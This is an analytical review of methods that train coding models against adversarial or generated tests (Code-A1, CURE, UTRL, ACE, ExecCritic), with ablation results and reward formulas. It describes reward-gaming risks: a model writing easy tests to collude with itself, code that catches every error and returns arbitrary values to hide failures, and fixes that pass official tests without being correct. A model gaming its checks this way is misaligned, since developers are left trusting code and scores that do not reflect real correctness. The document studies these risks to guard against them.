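Code-A1 had the highest average at every size, but it beat training with fixed tests by only 0.72, 1.01 and 0.35 points. Training with fixed tests achieved between 81% and 87% of the total improvement without training a second model. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so it's hard to tell how much of these leads is due to chance.

The paper describes the fixed tests as human-annotated, but that may be wrong. The questions came from KodCode, which He and colleagues describe as a dataset of questions, solutions and tests all written by language models. If the fixed tests also came from KodCode, the experiment compares one source of machine-written tests with another, and well-made human tests might do better than either.

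#### What each part added

The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, using the smallest model.

| Version | HumanEval+ | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 72.69% | 56.95% |
| Tester writes inputs but no answers | 70.69% | 56.59% |
| No store of past failures | 69.66% | 55.78% |
| Tester can't see the code | 68.66% | 55.00% |
| Fixed tests, for comparison | 71.15% | 56.23% |

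Without the store or the view of the code, the system did worse than fixed tests, so separating the two models was not enough to help. With the code hidden, two models averaged 55.00% and a single model averaged 55.88%.

HumanEval+ accounts for most of these drops. On MBPP+, another set of short exercises, the score rose slightly when the researchers removed the store, from 63.33% to 63.94%. The store may therefore be less important than the HumanEval+ figures suggest.

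An adapting tester may not be necessary either. The researchers trained a new 1.5B model on a fixed set of tests that the trained tester had written. It averaged 56.75%, only 0.20 points below the model trained against a tester that kept adapting. Most of the small advantage over the original fixed tests therefore came from better tests rather than from changing them during training. Producing those tests did require adversarial training, so the tester could be useful mainly for creating a good test suite.

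Using the tester to choose among programs worked nearly as well as training the coding model. At the 3B size, Wang and colleagues had the original coding model write 16 programs for each exercise and used the trained tester's suites to choose one. The average was 65.82%, compared with 66.15% for the trained coding model without selection. Combining the two gave 67.81%. Selection requires extra computing for every new task, while training is done only once.

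### Training without a reference solution

Code-A1 needs a correct program for every training question. The review *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that other methods replace that program with something else, and warns that "no ground-truth code" does not mean no reference supervision.

| Method | Who writes the tests | What it trusts during training | What the coding model learns from |
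|---|---|---|---|
| Code-A1 | A separate model that reads the code | A reference solution | Passing the generated tests |
| UTRL | A separate model that reads the task | A reference solution | Passing the generated tests |
| CURE | The coding model itself | A fixed set of tests | Passing the fixed tests |
| ACE | The coding model itself, inputs only | A fixed set of tests | Passing the fixed tests and not crashing |

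*Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced UTRL, the method closest to Code-A1. UTRL rewards a tester for exposing faults in the coding model's programs and rewards the coding model for passing the tests. Training requires a correct program for each task but no human-written tests. According to the project's web page, the 4B tester wrote better tests than GPT-4.1, and the coding model matched one trained on trusted tests. This makes UTRL useful where trusted tests are scarce, but it doesn't show that training against an adversary produces more general code than training on good tests.

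#### CURE

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, in which one model writes both programs and tests. CURE avoids collusion by basing the coding reward only on fixed tests, so the model can't raise that reward by writing easy tests.

To reward the tester, CURE sorts the model's programs into those that pass all the fixed tests, which it treats as correct, and those that don't. If every "correct" program passes a generated test, the test's reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it. If any "correct" program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

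For example, suppose the model writes four correct leap-year programs and three near misses, and the near misses fail one of the fixed tests. The new test "2100 is false" scores 3 because all three near misses fail it. "2028 is true" scores 0 because every program passes it. "2100 is true", which only the near misses pass, scores −3.

But suppose the fixed tests are only the four known cases. CURE would then label the near misses correct. If the model also wrote a program that always returns false, the test "2100 is false" would fail three programs labelled correct and pass the only one labelled wrong, for a reward of −1. The tester would learn to avoid the test that exposes the near misses. CURE can therefore train a model to reproduce the results of its fixed tests, but it penalises some tests that reveal bugs the fixed tests missed.

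The reward comes from a calculation about choosing among programs. Let p be the share of generated tests that are correct, a the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b the chance that a wrong program passes an incorrect test. If correct programs always fail incorrect tests, a correct program leads a wrong one by an average of

μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

passes per test. When μ is above zero, enough independent tests will almost always rank the correct program higher. In one experiment, CURE's reward brought a down to 36.5% and b to 9.1%, compared with 42.2% and 14.7% for a simpler reward that asked only whether correct programs passed. With CURE's figures, μ stays positive even if only one test in five is correct. If the tests and the wrong programs share a misunderstanding, however, b can be large enough to make μ negative, and adding tests then makes the choice worse.

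Across five benchmarks, training with CURE raised the single-attempt coding scores of 7B and 14B models by an average of 5.3 points and the share of correct tests they wrote by 37.8 points. The much larger gain in testing suggests that CURE mainly trains testers. Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model that started with much higher scores, gained only about 1.5 points in coding, although it was trained for fewer steps.

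In a separate experiment, the researchers used the trained 4B tester to supply the rewards for a 14B coding model, which improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. This is better evidence that generated tests can train a coding model, because here the rewards came from those tests. Like UTRL, the experiment shows that generated tests can replace trusted ones, but not that they work better.

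#### ACE

In *ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026), the attacker writes only an input, not the expected output, and the system records whether each program crashes or runs out of time. An input is useful if it breaks some programs but not others. If it breaks all of them, the system discards it as probably illegal.

This makes tests easy to write, but they can't detect the near miss or any other program that finishes with a wrong answer. ACE relies on fixed tests for that, and a program can become a training example after passing only 80% of them. A program can also avoid crashes by catching every error and returning an arbitrary value. Training would then reward code that hides its failures, a risk Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

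Single-attempt scores rose 4.7 to 10.2 points over the original 4B and 7B models, depending on the benchmark. Replacing the trained attacker with random tests lowered scores on CodeContests by about four points, so targeting the tests seems to matter.

The absolute scores are less reliable. The 4B model scores 46.7% on CodeContests in the main results, but what appears to be the same model scores 34.8% in the experiment with random tests. Huang and colleagues also report that ACE usually beats CURE, but in their evaluation CURE's 4B model scored 33.2% on the second version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 74.9% in CURE's own paper. Most of that gap must come from some difference in how the teams ran the model, so ACE's lead is hard to interpret.

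### A larger model on real projects

Code-A1, CURE and ACE trained models with 14 billion parameters or fewer on short, self-contained problems. *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to fix bugs in real projects. One copy learned to write tests and another to repair code.

The Test agent reads the bug report and the faulty project, but not the repair. The system accepts the agent's test if it runs properly and fails on the faulty code, then freezes the test. The Repair agent, which can't edit the test, writes a fix and has up to five chances to revise it using the test's output. If the fix passes, the system submits it immediately.

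During training, a valid test earned nothing unless it failed on the faulty code and passed on the official fix. Tests that met both conditions earned more if they also separated correct patches from incorrect ones. The researchers measured this with balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of correct patches accepted + share of wrong patches rejected) / 2

A test earned 1.0 if it judged every patch correctly, 0.5 if it made mistakes but had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.8, and 0.2 if its balanced accuracy was lower. Unlike Code-A1's tester, the Test agent did not learn against a partner that was improving at the same time, so this is closer to training with a good tester than to coevolution.

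| Repair agent | Tests written by | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 61.2% |
| Original | Original Test agent | 57.3% |
| Original | GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% |
| Trained | None | 68.3% |
| Trained | Trained Test agent | 72.6% |

The Repair agent solved about 20 fewer of the 500 tasks with bad tests than with no tests. If a test requires the wrong behaviour, the agent may keep changing a correct fix until it is wrong. Only 22.2% of the original Test agent's attempts produced a test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the official fix. Training raised that share to 62.2%.

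Training the Repair agent produced 7.1 points of the 11.4-point improvement, and adding the trained Test agent's feedback produced the other 4.3. The complete system also used more compute, as Tao and colleagues note, so some of the 4.3 points may come from the extra chances to revise. Even so, the 4.3-point gain is larger than Code-A1's lead over fixed tests, and it comes from a harder kind of task.

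An issue counted as solved if the agent's fix passed the benchmark's own tests. SWE-ABS hardened those tests, and about one in five previously accepted patches from earlier agents then failed. Re-grading the original and trained agents' patches with the hardened tests would show whether training made the fixes more general or mostly produced more fixes that pass the official tests.

In *Socratic-SWE* (2026), the adversary writes tasks instead of tests. A single model creates repair tasks in real projects that target weaknesses in its own earlier attempts, then learns to solve them. A validation step rejects tasks that are unsolvable or can't be reproduced.

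### What a higher score can hide

A model can score higher on a benchmark without becoming less prone to special cases. Suppose it writes 100 programs before training and 100 after, with these invented results:

| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong, and fails a basic suite | 30 | 20 |
| Wrong, but passes the basic suite | 10 | 14 |

The score rises by six points because the model makes fewer obvious mistakes. But it also writes more programs like the near miss, and a developer with only the basic suite would accept more wrong code than before. This could realistically happen, because HumanEval's original tests accepted a far larger share of GPT-4o's wrong programs than of a weak model's.

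Researchers could measure this directly with HumanEval+ by counting the programs that pass the original tests but fail the extended ones, before and after training. The same count for a model trained on fixed tests would show whether the adversary reduced this kind of mistake or just raised the number of correct programs. Code-A1 gives only the final scores on the extended suites.

Short exercises also give a model little reason to special-case particular inputs. A more demanding experiment would show the coding model a few examples of the required behaviour, as programmers often do, and measure how often its code fits only those examples. *LLM-Based Test Generation* recommends freezing a trained tester and evaluating it on new tasks and on mistakes from other families of coding models. The same precautions would suit trained coding models, because a model that has learned to pass one tester's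 tests may still fail those of another that looks for different bugs.
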